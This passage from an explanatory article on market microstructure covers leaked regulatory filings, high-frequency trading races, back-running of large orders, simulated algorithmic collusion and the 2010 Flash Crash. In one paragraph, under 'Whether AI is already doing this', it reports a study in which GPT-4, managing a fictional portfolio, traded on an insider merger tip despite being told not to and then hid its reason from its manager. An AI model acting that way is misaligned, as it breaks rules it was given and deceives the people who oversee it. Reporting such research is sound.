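| A trader buys on a leaked disclosure | Illegal if someone deceived others or broke a duty | Moves towards value before publication | Whoever sells during the leak |
| A trader predicts a disclosure, or an investor's next orders, from public data | Legal | Moves towards value if the prediction is right | Whoever sells too early, or the investor whose orders the trader predicts |
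| A trader reacts first once the news is public | Legal | Moves towards value slightly sooner | Whoever has not yet updated their quotes |

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 100,000 shares at $100, and the price impact is again one cent per 1,000 shares. If the broker first buys 10,000 shares for itself, the price rises by 10 cents and the client pays about $10,000 more. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, prohibits this, with some exceptions.

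The US has no general ban on trading with better information than others. Trading on a leak is usually illegal only if it involves deception, such as a company insider breaking a duty to shareholders. Hacking can also count as deception. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued a hacker and several traders over unpublished earnings reports stolen from its own filing system.

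Traders who work from public data face less legal risk. In 2010 the SEC described "order anticipation" as finding a large buyer or seller without any breach of duty or other misconduct, for example with pattern-recognition software. According to *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020), most people accept, if reluctantly, that this is legal. Reacting first to news is also legal, provided the news is public. Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation FD has barred companies from giving important news to selected investors first. But the rule applies to companies and not to the SEC, whose own distribution system was the source of the best-documented leak.

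### Filings that reached subscribers first

US companies and their insiders send disclosures to the SEC's EDGAR system, which posts them on a public website. In 2014 a contractor also sent each filing to about 40 subscribers, who paid roughly $15,000 a year, according to *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* (Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, 2014). The SEC's documentation indicated that subscribers never received a filing before the public did.

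Rogers, Skinner and Zechman (2017), in *Run EDGAR Run*, found that paying subscribers to the SEC's EDGAR feed usually received Form 4 filings before the public. Directors, officers and large shareholders use these filings to report trades in their own company's shares. Alpha Architect's *Run EDGAR Run* (2015), a summary of an earlier draft, reports that 57% of 4,782 filings reached subscribers first. On average, a filing took 30 seconds to reach subscribers and 40 seconds to reach the public. This ten-second average includes filings that gave subscribers no advantage, so their average lead was longer when they did receive a filing first.

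When feed subscribers received a disclosure before the public did, prices, trading volume and spreads began to move about 30 seconds before the public posting. When subscribers had no lead, most of the reaction came at posting, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How high-frequency traders get an edge*. The feed was therefore the likely cause of the early moves, because a leak from elsewhere should have moved prices early in both cases.

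*Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information* (Bolandnazar, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) uses the same flaw to study how people trade on private information that may become public at any moment. The sample has 36,352 filings from June to October 2014, and companies filed more than 95% of them in response to unexpected events, according to a summary by Jiang, Jackson and colleagues (2019). The delay depended on how busy the SEC's servers were, so neither the companies nor the traders could control it. In the earlier draft by Jackson and colleagues, the median delay was 26 seconds, but a quarter of the filings were delayed by 172 seconds or more.

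Traders with a head start want to buy slowly to limit their price impact, but they also want to finish before the public finds out. They could roughly estimate how long they had from the time of day, since publication delays were longest just after the market closed at 4 p.m. Bolandnazar and colleagues found that traders placed their first order later and traded less intensively when they could expect a long delay. They traded fastest on Schedule 13D filings, which reveal that an investor who wants to influence a company owns more than 5% of it. These filings move prices a lot and are easy to understand.

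Jackson and colleagues estimated what the head start was worth, using 3,394 filings with at least one trade before the public release. For every additional 100 seconds of delay, the price moved another 6 to 9 basis points towards its level the next day, or $600 to $900 on a position of $1 million. For filings that moved the price by more than 2%, the figure was about 25 basis points. Nobody could have earned all of this, because the calculation classifies news as good or bad using the next day's price.

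After receiving a filing, traders needed minutes to work out what it meant. Prices barely moved during the first 100 seconds and took five to six minutes to reflect half of the eventual effect. An LLM can read a filing in seconds, so a 26-second lead would probably be worth more today than it was in 2014.

The leak also misled investors who did not receive it. When the delay was longer than 100 seconds, 20–30% of the price move after the public release reversed within four days. There was no such reversal after shorter delays. Jackson and colleagues think the reversals happened because people reading the website traded on the news without realising it was already in the price. The leak therefore made prices more accurate for a minute or two and then, in some cases, less accurate for days.

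The SEC's chair promised in December 2014 to end the subscribers' advantage. A later SEC guide for subscribers describes a feed that sends out filings after they appear on the website.

Company insiders have a much longer head start than 26 seconds, because US companies have four business days to report a major event on Form 8-K. *The 8-K Trading Gap* covers 15,419 of these reports in which insiders traded between the event and the filing. Their trades earned an average of 42 basis points more than expected, and their open-market purchases earned 163 more. An insider who trades on important unpublished news breaks the law, but average returns can't show which insiders did so.

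### Races measured in microseconds

Traders can still compete to be the first to act on information that is already public. Suppose the price of stock index futures jumps, and everybody can see from this that the $100 share is now worth $100.03. A dealer is still offering it at $100.01. Fast traders send orders to buy at that price, while the dealer tries to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins, even if the next is only a few millionths of a second behind.

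Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races, because a failed order leaves no trace in the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (published in a journal in 2022), obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, including the failures. They counted a race when four conditions held:

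- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- Either all of them tried to trade, or some tried to trade while others tried to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived too close together for the second to be a response to the first. The limit was typically about 180 microseconds and never more than 500.

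Each share in the FTSE 100 index had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. The races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day per share but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The average win was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when measured against the price one second later. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth £60 million a year in total in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. Their global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race, and they assume that other exchanges resemble London in 2015.

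Dealers widen their spreads to recover what they lose to faster traders, so other investors pay more to trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this cost at 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. The average spread that traders actually paid was about 3.1 basis points, so eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by about 17%.

The fastest trader corrects the price only a few microseconds sooner, because slower traders had seen the same signal and were already sending the same order. Nobody learns anything new about the company, so the benefit to efficiency is close to zero, although the cost to an ordinary household is also tiny.

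LLMs are much too slow for these races, because taking a second to rate a headline is thousands of times too long. They have a better chance with documents that no simple rule can interpret. Rogers and colleagues also studied 16,657 insider filings from 2012 and 2013 that the Dow Jones news service reported after the SEC had posted them, usually 20 to 30 seconds later. Prices moved when the filing appeared and again when Dow Jones reported it, according to Chicago Booth. The market had not fully reacted to the filing, so a program that could read it within a few seconds could have bought before the news story came out.

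### Following a large investor's orders

A fund that wants to buy 500,000 shares usually splits the purchase into small orders over several hours or days to limit its price impact. If other traders notice the pattern, they can buy the same shares and profit from the rest of the fund's buying. Yang and Zhu call this back-running, because the traders learn from orders that the exchange has already filled.

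Their model extends Kyle's to two periods, which they interpret as the two halves of a trading day. In the morning, an investor who knows the share's value places an order. Back-runners, who know nothing about the company, then get an estimate of the size of that order. In the afternoon, they trade alongside the investor. If the morning order depended only on the share's value, a back-runner who saw it exactly would know the value too. The investor therefore adds a random amount:

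morning order = β × (value − price) + random amount

The random amount costs the investor money, since it sometimes means buying too much or too little. But it hides part of what the investor knows. With one investor, J back-runners who see the order perfectly, and equal uninformed trading in both periods, its variance is

σ<sub>z</sub>² = σ<sub>u</sub>² × [J/(J + 2) − 1/(1 + ((J + 2)/(J + 1))²)]

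where σ<sub>u</sub> is again the typical size of the uninformed flow. With one back-runner, deliberate noise makes up about 8% of the variance of the morning order. With ten, it makes up about 45%.

The effect on prices depends on how accurately the back-runners can estimate the investor's morning trades. If their estimates are poor, improving them leads the investor to trade less in the morning so that its trades reveal less. This makes the morning price less accurate but usually makes the afternoon price more accurate. If their estimates are already good, the investor uses random orders to disguise its trades instead of trading less, and further improvement makes both prices more accurate. Yang and Zhu suggest that these mixed effects could reconcile the favourable results of Brogaard and colleagues on high-frequency traders with Weller's finding that algorithms leave less information in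 prices before earnings reports.

In the model, the investor gets the information for free, so back-running cannot discourage research. In practice, it could do so by reducing the profit from research. Suppose again that only one fund knows the $100 share is worth $110, and that it buys 500,000 shares, which raises the price to $105. The fund pays $102.50 on average and makes $3.75 million once the price reaches $110. Now suppose back-runners buy one share for every two that the fund buys. The price rises to $107.50, closer to the share's $110 value, but the fund pays $103.75 on average and its profit falls to about $3.1 million.

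If the research costs $1 million, the fund will still do it, and back-running makes the price more accurate. If it costs $3.5 million, the research is no longer profitable, so the fund won't do it and the price stays at $100 until the company announces the news. Back-running is therefore most likely to deter expensive research that is barely profitable. However, in Yang and Zhu's model, when there are many back-runners, better estimates can reduce the back-runners' profits and increase the investor's, because the back-runners end up trading on the noise as well.

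High-frequency firms seem to follow large orders, but only after several hours. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) studied Swedish shares from 2011 to 2013, when the exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade. Four large institutions supplied records of 5,136 orders averaging $2.2 million. When an institution started buying, ten high-frequency firms as a group sold to it. If the order lasted more than about seven hours, the firms switched sides and bought more than they had sold. They did not switch in similar market conditions when none of the four institutions had an order.

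When the firms' trading in the same direction as an institution rose by one standard deviation, the institution's order cost $4,480 more, or about 20 basis points of the average order. The firms' gross profit rose by only $850. Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that the firms caused the extra cost. The firms tended to follow the best-informed orders, which would have moved the price anyway. They may also have lost money at first, while selling to the institutions, in which case other investors got cheaper trades at the expense of those with the largest orders.

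Evidence from Canada comes closer to establishing a cause. A regulatory change there reduced high-frequency trading by making it more expensive to send large numbers of messages to exchanges. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, used this change to show that high-frequency trading raises institutions' costs, especially when the institutions are well informed. High-frequency firms often compete with an institution to buy or sell the same shares. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute about a third of this competition to back-running and the rest to firms managing their own holdings.

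Their follow-up, *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (2020), found that the change also widened bid-ask spreads. Large, informed trades became cheaper, while small, uninformed ones became more expensive. Reducing back-running may therefore encourage research, but small investors bear some of the cost.

### Whether AI is already doing this

None of these studies is evidence of AI front-running. Their data predate ChatGPT and do not show which traders used machine learning. The Canadian firms seem to have predicted institutions' orders from past price moves and imbalances between buying and selling. Machine learning is well suited to such data, but simpler statistical rules could use them too.

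The closest evidence on LLMs comes from a simulation. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a fictional portfolio, put it under pressure to improve its results, and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the reason from its manager. The simulation shows that an LLM agent can trade on inside information and hide it, but not how often agents do so in real firms.

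There is better evidence that AI can predict what companies and investors will disclose, which is legal if the data are public. In *Man versus Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) used an older form of machine learning to forecast companies' earnings. Analysts' forecasts were on average higher than the machine's, and the shares for which they were higher by the most had lower returns afterwards. The LLM scores in Lehner and Lopez-Lira's study also predicted which forecasts analysts would raise, so a fund with such scores could buy before the analysts raised them. If the scores are right, the fund's trades also bring information into prices sooner.

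Funds' trades are partly predictable too. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen used machine learning to predict the direction of mutual fund managers' trades and were right about 71% of the time. The most predictable managers performed worst, and the positions that were hardest to predict did best. The trades that are easiest to predict therefore seem to contain the least information about value. Buying ahead of them could still be profitable if the fund's own orders push up the price, but the profit would come from the fund's investors, and prices would become little more accurate. The study measured how predictable the trades were, not whether anyone traded on the predictions.

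Copying disclosed trades is simpler, because the copier only has to wait for the disclosure, but that wait is the main problem. US insiders have two business days to report a trade, members of Congress have up to 45 days, and large investment managers report their quarter-end holdings up to 45 days after the quarter ends. An AI program can read a filing in seconds, but it can't shorten the days or weeks of delay before the filing appears.

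In a January 2026 paper, Ozlen and Batumoglu found that 70–80% of the apparent return on insiders' trades came before the filing was public, according to the newsletter writer Johnsen. If an insider's purchase seems to earn 5%, someone who copies it after the disclosure can expect only 1% to 1.5% before trading costs.

The same problem applies to copying politicians' trades. *Captain Gains on Capitol Hill* (Wei and Zhou, 2025) found that after rising to leadership positions, members of the US Congress outperformed similar colleagues by 47 percentage points a year. People who copy the leaders can share in such gains only to the extent that prices rise after the trades are disclosed. These figures indicate a limit on what any person or program can earn by copying. They do not show how much money people use AI tools to invest in disclosed trades, or whether this copying moves prices.

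### Companies that write for machines

Companies know that programs read their disclosures, and some seem to adjust their wording accordingly. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2020; journal version 2023) uses the SEC's server records to estimate how many downloads of each company's filings came from programs. Machine downloads of all companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that could expect more machine readers published filings that were easier for software to process, for example with tables that a program could separate from the text.

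Companies with many machine readers also changed their wording. Many programs rated the tone of a filing by counting negative words from a list. Early programs often used a general-purpose list from Harvard, which includes words such as "tax", "cost" and "liability" that are routine in company accounts. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for financial documents, and it quickly became popular. After that, companies with many machine readers began to avoid words on the new list more than words found only on the Harvard list. Companies that only wanted to sound more positive to human readers would have had little reason to make that distinction, or to start making it in 2011.

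Executives seem to have adapted their voices too. At companies with many machine readers, managers sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, as measured by voice-analysis software. This result is less conclusive than the one on wording, because no event like the release of the 2011 list marks when the incentive changed.

If a company uses fewer negative words to describe a bad quarter, a program that counts those words will rate the news too highly. Its users may then pay too much for the stock. Many programs use the same word list, so they make the same error. Replacing single words works less well on LLMs, which take context into account. But a company can give its draft to the same LLMs that investors use and revise it until the ratings improve, without changing any of the facts.

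## Trading algorithms that learn to collude or manipulate

Trading programs that learn by trial and error in the same market may learn to compete less with each other, even though nobody programmed them to cooperate and they cannot communicate. Economists call this tacit algorithmic collusion. In simulations, it makes prices less informative, and algorithms that plan ahead can also make prices less stable.

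### How a trader learns an order size

A reinforcement-learning trader starts with no theory of the market. It tries different orders, records the profit from each, and gradually favours those that have paid best. In a simple version called Q-learning, the program keeps a table with a row for each market situation and a column for each order size. Each cell holds an estimate of what that order is worth in that situation. After every trade, the program updates one cell:

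new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α (alpha) determines how much the latest result counts, and ρ (rho) is the weight on future profits.

Suppose news makes the $100 share worth $110, and the trader can buy 250,000 or 350,000 shares. Its table lists estimated values of $1.1 million for the smaller order and $1.2 million for the larger one, so it buys 350,000. By chance, other people buy heavily in the same round, and everyone pays $112. The trader loses $2 a share, or $700,000. If α is 0.1 and we leave out future rounds, the estimate for the larger order falls to 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (−0.7), or $1.01 million. This is now lower than the estimate for the smaller order, so the trader buys 250,000 shares next time.

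The program sometimes places a random order, because if it always chose the order that looked best, it might never discover that another order had done badly only by chance. It places random orders less often as it gains experience.

### Why informed traders earn more by holding back

Suppose two traders know that the share is worth $110. As before, every 1,000 shares of net buying raises the price by one cent, and all orders in a round execute at the same final price, as in Kyle's model.

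| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333,000 each | $106.67 | $1.11 million each |
| Both hold back | 250,000 each | $105.00 | $1.25 million each |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 250,000 and 375,000 | $106.25 | $0.94 million and $1.41 million |

Each trader's purchases raise the price for both, but a competing trader considers only its own costs, so both buy more than would be best for them as a pair. If both hold back, each earns 12.5% more, but either could earn even more for one round by increasing its purchases while the other holds back. Holding back also makes the price less accurate, leaving it $5 below the share's value instead of $3.33.

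### The simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs would learn to hold back. In each round of their simulation, a new asset trades once and then pays out its value, much like an option on its last day. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Informed speculators, two in the main version, know the asset's value exactly. They are the Q-learning programs.
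- Noise traders place random orders.
- Some investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sets the price. It tries to avoid holding a large inventory and to keep the price close to the value it infers from the orders.

Each speculator's table has one cell for every combination of previous price, previous value, current value and order size. With 31 possible prices, ten possible values and 15 order sizes, that makes 46,500 cells.

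Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where profits fall between competition and a perfect cartel:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

They measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of the speculators' combined orders by the variance of the noise traders' orders. In the example above, moving from competition to a cartel reduces informed buying by a quarter and this measure by 44%.

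### Punishment triggered by prices

When there was very little noise trading and many investors ignored news, Δ was about 0.75, and the speculators earned about 10% more than under competition. In the two-trader example, a Δ of 0.75 would leave the price at about $105.83 instead of $106.67.

Dou and colleagues explain how the programs get there:

1. At first, both speculators place mostly random orders. Against a random opponent, large orders pay best.
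2. As random orders become rarer, both speculators place large orders in every round. They push up each other's prices, and their estimates for large orders fall.
3. After rounds in which the price moved only moderately, small orders eventually look better than large ones. Once both speculators place small orders, the price keeps moving moderately, and the estimates for small orders rise.
4. After a strong price move, large orders still look best. If one speculator trades too much, both place large orders in the next round and both earn less.

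The last step works as a punishment for deviating from collusion, although the programs only match situations to profits. To test this, the researchers added unexpected noise orders to the market after training. An extra order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% made both speculators trade more aggressively in the next round, and slightly more aggressively in the round after that. The noise thus triggered the punishment although neither program had deviated. When the researchers removed the previous price from the tables, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the punishment was sustaining it.

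This route works only if each speculator can tell clearly from prices what the other did. It was the main route when the typical noise order was about 3% of the size of a speculator's order, but not when it was about 20%. Uninformed trading in real stock markets is probably much heavier than that.

### Caution learned from bad luck

With more noise, the programs stopped punishing each other but still earned more than they would have under competition. In the main high-noise test, the noise orders were about as large as a speculator's own. Each speculator earned about 54 units a round, the same as in the low-noise market, compared with the 49 or so that the model's formulas imply under competition.

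The trader that lost $700,000 shows why. It stopped buying 350,000 shares afterward, so it had little chance to learn that the order was usually profitable. If other people had happened to sell in that round, the price might have been $103 and the trader would have made $2.45 million. Its estimate for the larger order would have risen to about $1.33 million, which is too high, but it would have kept placing that order, and more ordinary results would have corrected the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and it affects large orders most. If both traders learn to avoid large orders, both earn more.

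Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The routes respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Punishment | Learned caution |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise trading and many investors who ignore news | Heavy noise trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| After one speculator trades more aggressively | Both do so in the next round | The other doesn't react |
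| More noise trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| More weight on future profits | More collusion | Little effect |
| More speculators | Less collusion, from four upwards | Less collusion |
| Who lost money in the main tests | Investors who ignore news (108 units a round) | Investors who ignore news (88) and noise traders (20) |

If few investors ignore news, learned caution arises even when noise trading is low. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so the speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. As a result, noise dominates the price, and neither speculator can use it to monitor the other.

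### Whether this is collusion

Fortune (2025) reported that AI traders form price-fixing cartels when left unsupervised. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, while the Wharton researchers themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by traders' behaviour, regardless of intent. Traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and if each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. The paper acknowledges that learned caution might not count as collusion under the stricter definition in earlier research on pricing algorithms, but includes it because it harms liquidity and prices in much the same way.

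Brown's objection applies better to learned caution than to punishment. A trader who places smaller orders after a large loss is behaving normally, and "collusion" is a misleading word for two traders who do so independently. Punishment is harder to dismiss as ordinary market behaviour. The competitive benchmark already allows for large traders limiting their orders to avoid moving the price, and the extra profit in the low-noise market depends on each program reacting to signs that the other has traded too much.

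### From the simulation to a real market

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their strategies settled. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, that would take between three and about 8,500 years. At a thousand trades a second, it would take between six hours and about eight years.

In a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Hao Yang, a finance researcher in Lugano, asked whether traders really train programs for as long as the paper's simulation does, whether they have enough data, and how the programs would cope when market conditions change. The rules and the distribution of values in the simulation never change.

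The paper partly answers the first question. Hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before trading with them. But in the main experiments, the speculators learned by trading against each other. Real funds would train their programs separately, each against its own guess about competitors, so the programs might not recognise each other's behaviour when they met.

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because an algorithm can't detect whether it is in a laboratory. This is a good argument about how the algorithm behaves, but it doesn't show that the simulated market resembles a real one. In the simulation, all the speculators are given a share's exact value, whereas real funds disagree about what a share is worth.

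Competition also makes collusion harder. Collusion weakened as Dou and colleagues increased the number of speculators to nine. Their simulations did not let new traders enter partway through. In the two-trader example, a third informed trader who saw the others holding back could buy 250,000 shares, push the price to $107.50 and earn $625,000. The other two would each lose half their profit.

A competitor could also use a better algorithm. In a draft from March 2025, Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how sophisticated their learning would be. The programs tended to settle on less advanced learning, even though each could have gained by upgrading alone, because if one upgraded, the others would follow and everyone's profits would fall. This shows that better technology doesn't automatically end collusion, but it is weaker evidence about a newcomer that has never shared in the collusive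 profits and has nothing to lose by competing.

Even if the results carry over, they compare collusion with ideal competition, not with a market that has no informed algorithms. In the example, collusion leaves the price at $105.83 instead of $106.67, but without informed traders it would stay near $100. Yang also points out that learned caution can be stabilising. In Yang's own simulations of currency crises, Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often and so avoided setting off crises.

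### When the design rules out punishment

Gufler and colleagues simulated reinforcement-learning programs trading in a market based on ten US shares. Their simulation helps to separate collusion from other problems with learning. The programs use neural networks instead of a table, so they can respond to small differences in prices and signals and choose positions of any size. They receive only information that doesn't depend on past trades, so they can't detect that a competitor has traded too much and have no way to punish it.

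Noise from experimental trades still made prices less efficient than they would have been with fully rational traders, but the programs made different errors from those in the Q-learning market. They increased their positions too much as the number of traders grew, and when they managed more money, they didn't reduce their positions enough to allow for their greater price impact. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always lead programs to trade too cautiously. Whether they trade too cautiously or too aggressively, and by how much, depends on the algorithm and the market.

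Gufler and colleagues warn that a program tested alone on past prices can look better than it will perform among other learning programs. They also found that adding programs made the market more liquid, though less liquid than rational traders would have made it. Dou and colleagues found that more collusion made their Q-learning market less liquid. These findings can both be true because Gufler and colleagues compared against a market with fewer algorithms, while Dou and colleagues compared against one whose algorithms competed harder.

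### Algorithms that plan ahead

Q-learning traders react to what has worked before. In a newer working paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji add a planning module that helps each program anticipate how its trades today will change the market later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs, who bet on prices returning to value, have limited means to trade against these investors.

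Suppose two speculators learn that the $100 share is worth $110. They gradually buy a million shares between them, paying $105 on average and raising the price to $110. Feedback investors see the rise and buy another million, which raises the price to $120. The speculators then sell all their shares at an average of $115, and the price falls back to $110. The speculators have made $10 million, twice what they would have made if the price had risen to $110 and stayed there. The feedback investors have lost $5 million.

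This is harder to coordinate than placing smaller orders. Once the price reaches $120, each speculator wants to sell first. If one sells its 500,000 shares before the other, it gets $117.50 a share instead of $115, while the other gets only $112.50. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan made in advance stops being attractive when the time comes to carry it out. Also, if one speculator fails to join in and no large bubble forms, the others find it hard to punish that speculator.

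In the simulations, the planning programs overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate form of price-triggered punishment. When feedback trading was strong, they learned to create bubbles and sell together, again without communicating. They could also push prices too low and then buy.

The planning result connects inefficiency with fragility. In the first paper, collusion makes prices react too little to news, which is inefficient but not unstable, whereas planning makes them react too much. At the peak, the share is overpriced by $10, and it will fall by that amount when the speculators sell as planned, even if there is no bad news about the company and nobody has to sell because they have run out of money.

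The scheme works only if arbitrageurs have limited capital and many people keep buying after price rises despite losing money to the speculators. If arbitrageurs had enough capital, they would sell as soon as the price passed $110, and the speculators would have no bubble to sell into. Goldstein describes both papers as work in progress, and the planning result is best read as a demonstration that such manipulation is possible.

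### Evidence from real markets

So far, nobody has documented a real stock market in which trading algorithms learned to collude or to create bubbles. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Nasdaq has an SEC-approved order type based on reinforcement learning, but its use is not evidence of collusion. In their March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues also mention a comment by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input, but the comment doesn't identify a case that anyone could check.

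The closest real-world evidence comes from product markets. Assad and co-authors found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when competing stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. Unlike petrol stations, which can see their rivals' posted prices, traders see only a market price that combines everyone's orders.

Human dealers have been suspected of colluding in stock markets. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that Nasdaq dealers in many large shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. The missing prices were easy to see in public data. Algorithms that collude by placing smaller orders would leave no gap in quoted prices and would look much like traders who were less sure of their information.

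## How simultaneous selling becomes a crash

Many investors may sell a share at the same time because they hold the same positions, misread the same headline or use programs that have learned to sell together. Usually the price falls, other people buy and the price recovers. A crash happens only if the fall in price forces some investors to sell and the dealers who normally buy from them run out of capacity or withdraw.

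### How one sale leads to another

Borrowing is a common reason for forced sales. Suppose a fund holds 100,000 of the $100 shares, paid for with $2.5 million of its own money and $7.5 million of borrowed money. Its lender allows it to hold at most $4 of shares for each dollar of its own money. If the price falls to $99, the fund loses $100,000 and has $2.4 million of its own money left. It may now hold only $9.6 million of shares, but it has $9.9 million, so it must sell about 3,000 shares for $300,000. In general, a fund at a limit of L dollars of shares per dollar of its own money must sell L − 1 dollars of shares for every dollar it loses.

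Loss limits can force investors to sell even if they haven't borrowed. A stop-loss order triggers an automatic sale once the price falls to a set level. Funds with a volatility target reduce their holdings whenever prices start to swing more.

Let r be the further selling that each share sold causes. One sale leads to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on:

total = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

Multiplying the total by r gives the same series without its first term. The difference between the two is therefore 1, so

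total = 1 / (1 − r)

This holds only if r is below 1. Otherwise each round of selling is at least as large as the one before, and the selling continues until new buyers arrive, the exchange halts trading or the sellers have nothing left to sell.

The value of r depends on how much people have to sell when the price falls and on how far each sale moves the price:

r = shares sold per dollar of price fall × λ

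Suppose investors have to sell 20,000 shares for each dollar the price falls, as funds like the one above would if they held about 670,000 shares between them. Another fund then sells 200,000 shares because it needs cash. The outcome depends on how many dealers are still willing to buy:

| Price impact (λ) per 1,000 shares | r | Multiplier | Total shares sold | Price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.2 | 1.25 | 250,000 | $2.50 |
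| 2.5 cents | 0.5 | 2 | 400,000 | $10 |
| 4 cents | 0.8 | 5 | 1,000,000 | $40 |

When λ quadruples, the price falls 16 times as far, because four times as many shares are sold and each one moves the price four times as much. At 5 cents, r would reach 1.

If ten funds sell on the same signal instead of one, the initial sale is ten times as large, but r stays the same unless the funds also share a lender's limit or a loss rule. In August 2007, the quantitative funds had both similar positions and high leverage.

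In real markets, r changes from minute to minute. It falls when low prices attract buyers, and it jumps when the price reaches a level where many investors have placed stop-loss orders.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). It had recovered about two-thirds of the loss by the close. The joint investigation report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index then worth about $55,000. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the report in edited form.

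| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | Worries about Greek debt have pushed the Dow down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis have shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
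| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. Standing offers to buy are down to $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safeguard stops trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds collapse, although the index is recovering. |
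| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |

The selling program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, the extra volume made the program sell faster. Each contract it sold that changed hands n times raised its target for the next minute by 0.09n contracts. With five trades per contract, r for this loop alone would be 0.45, and it would reach 1 at a little over 11 trades per contract.

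The collapse in individual shares had a different cause. Many dealers' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been some disaster they hadn't heard about. Some widened their spreads and many left the market. Orders to buy or sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because they were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. Even so, over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price.

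*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010. It classifies 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded very often but held small positions. Over the four days, this group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the 13 minutes before the low on 6 May, investors who were building up or reducing positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. The high-frequency traders and market makers could absorb only a fraction of that, so most of it went to traders who bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

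The high-frequency traders' response to price changes was statistically the same during the crash as on the three days before. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both findings can be true, because selling 2,000 contracts quickly is routine when there are many buyers but can push the price down sharply when few are left.

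### The dispute over the cause

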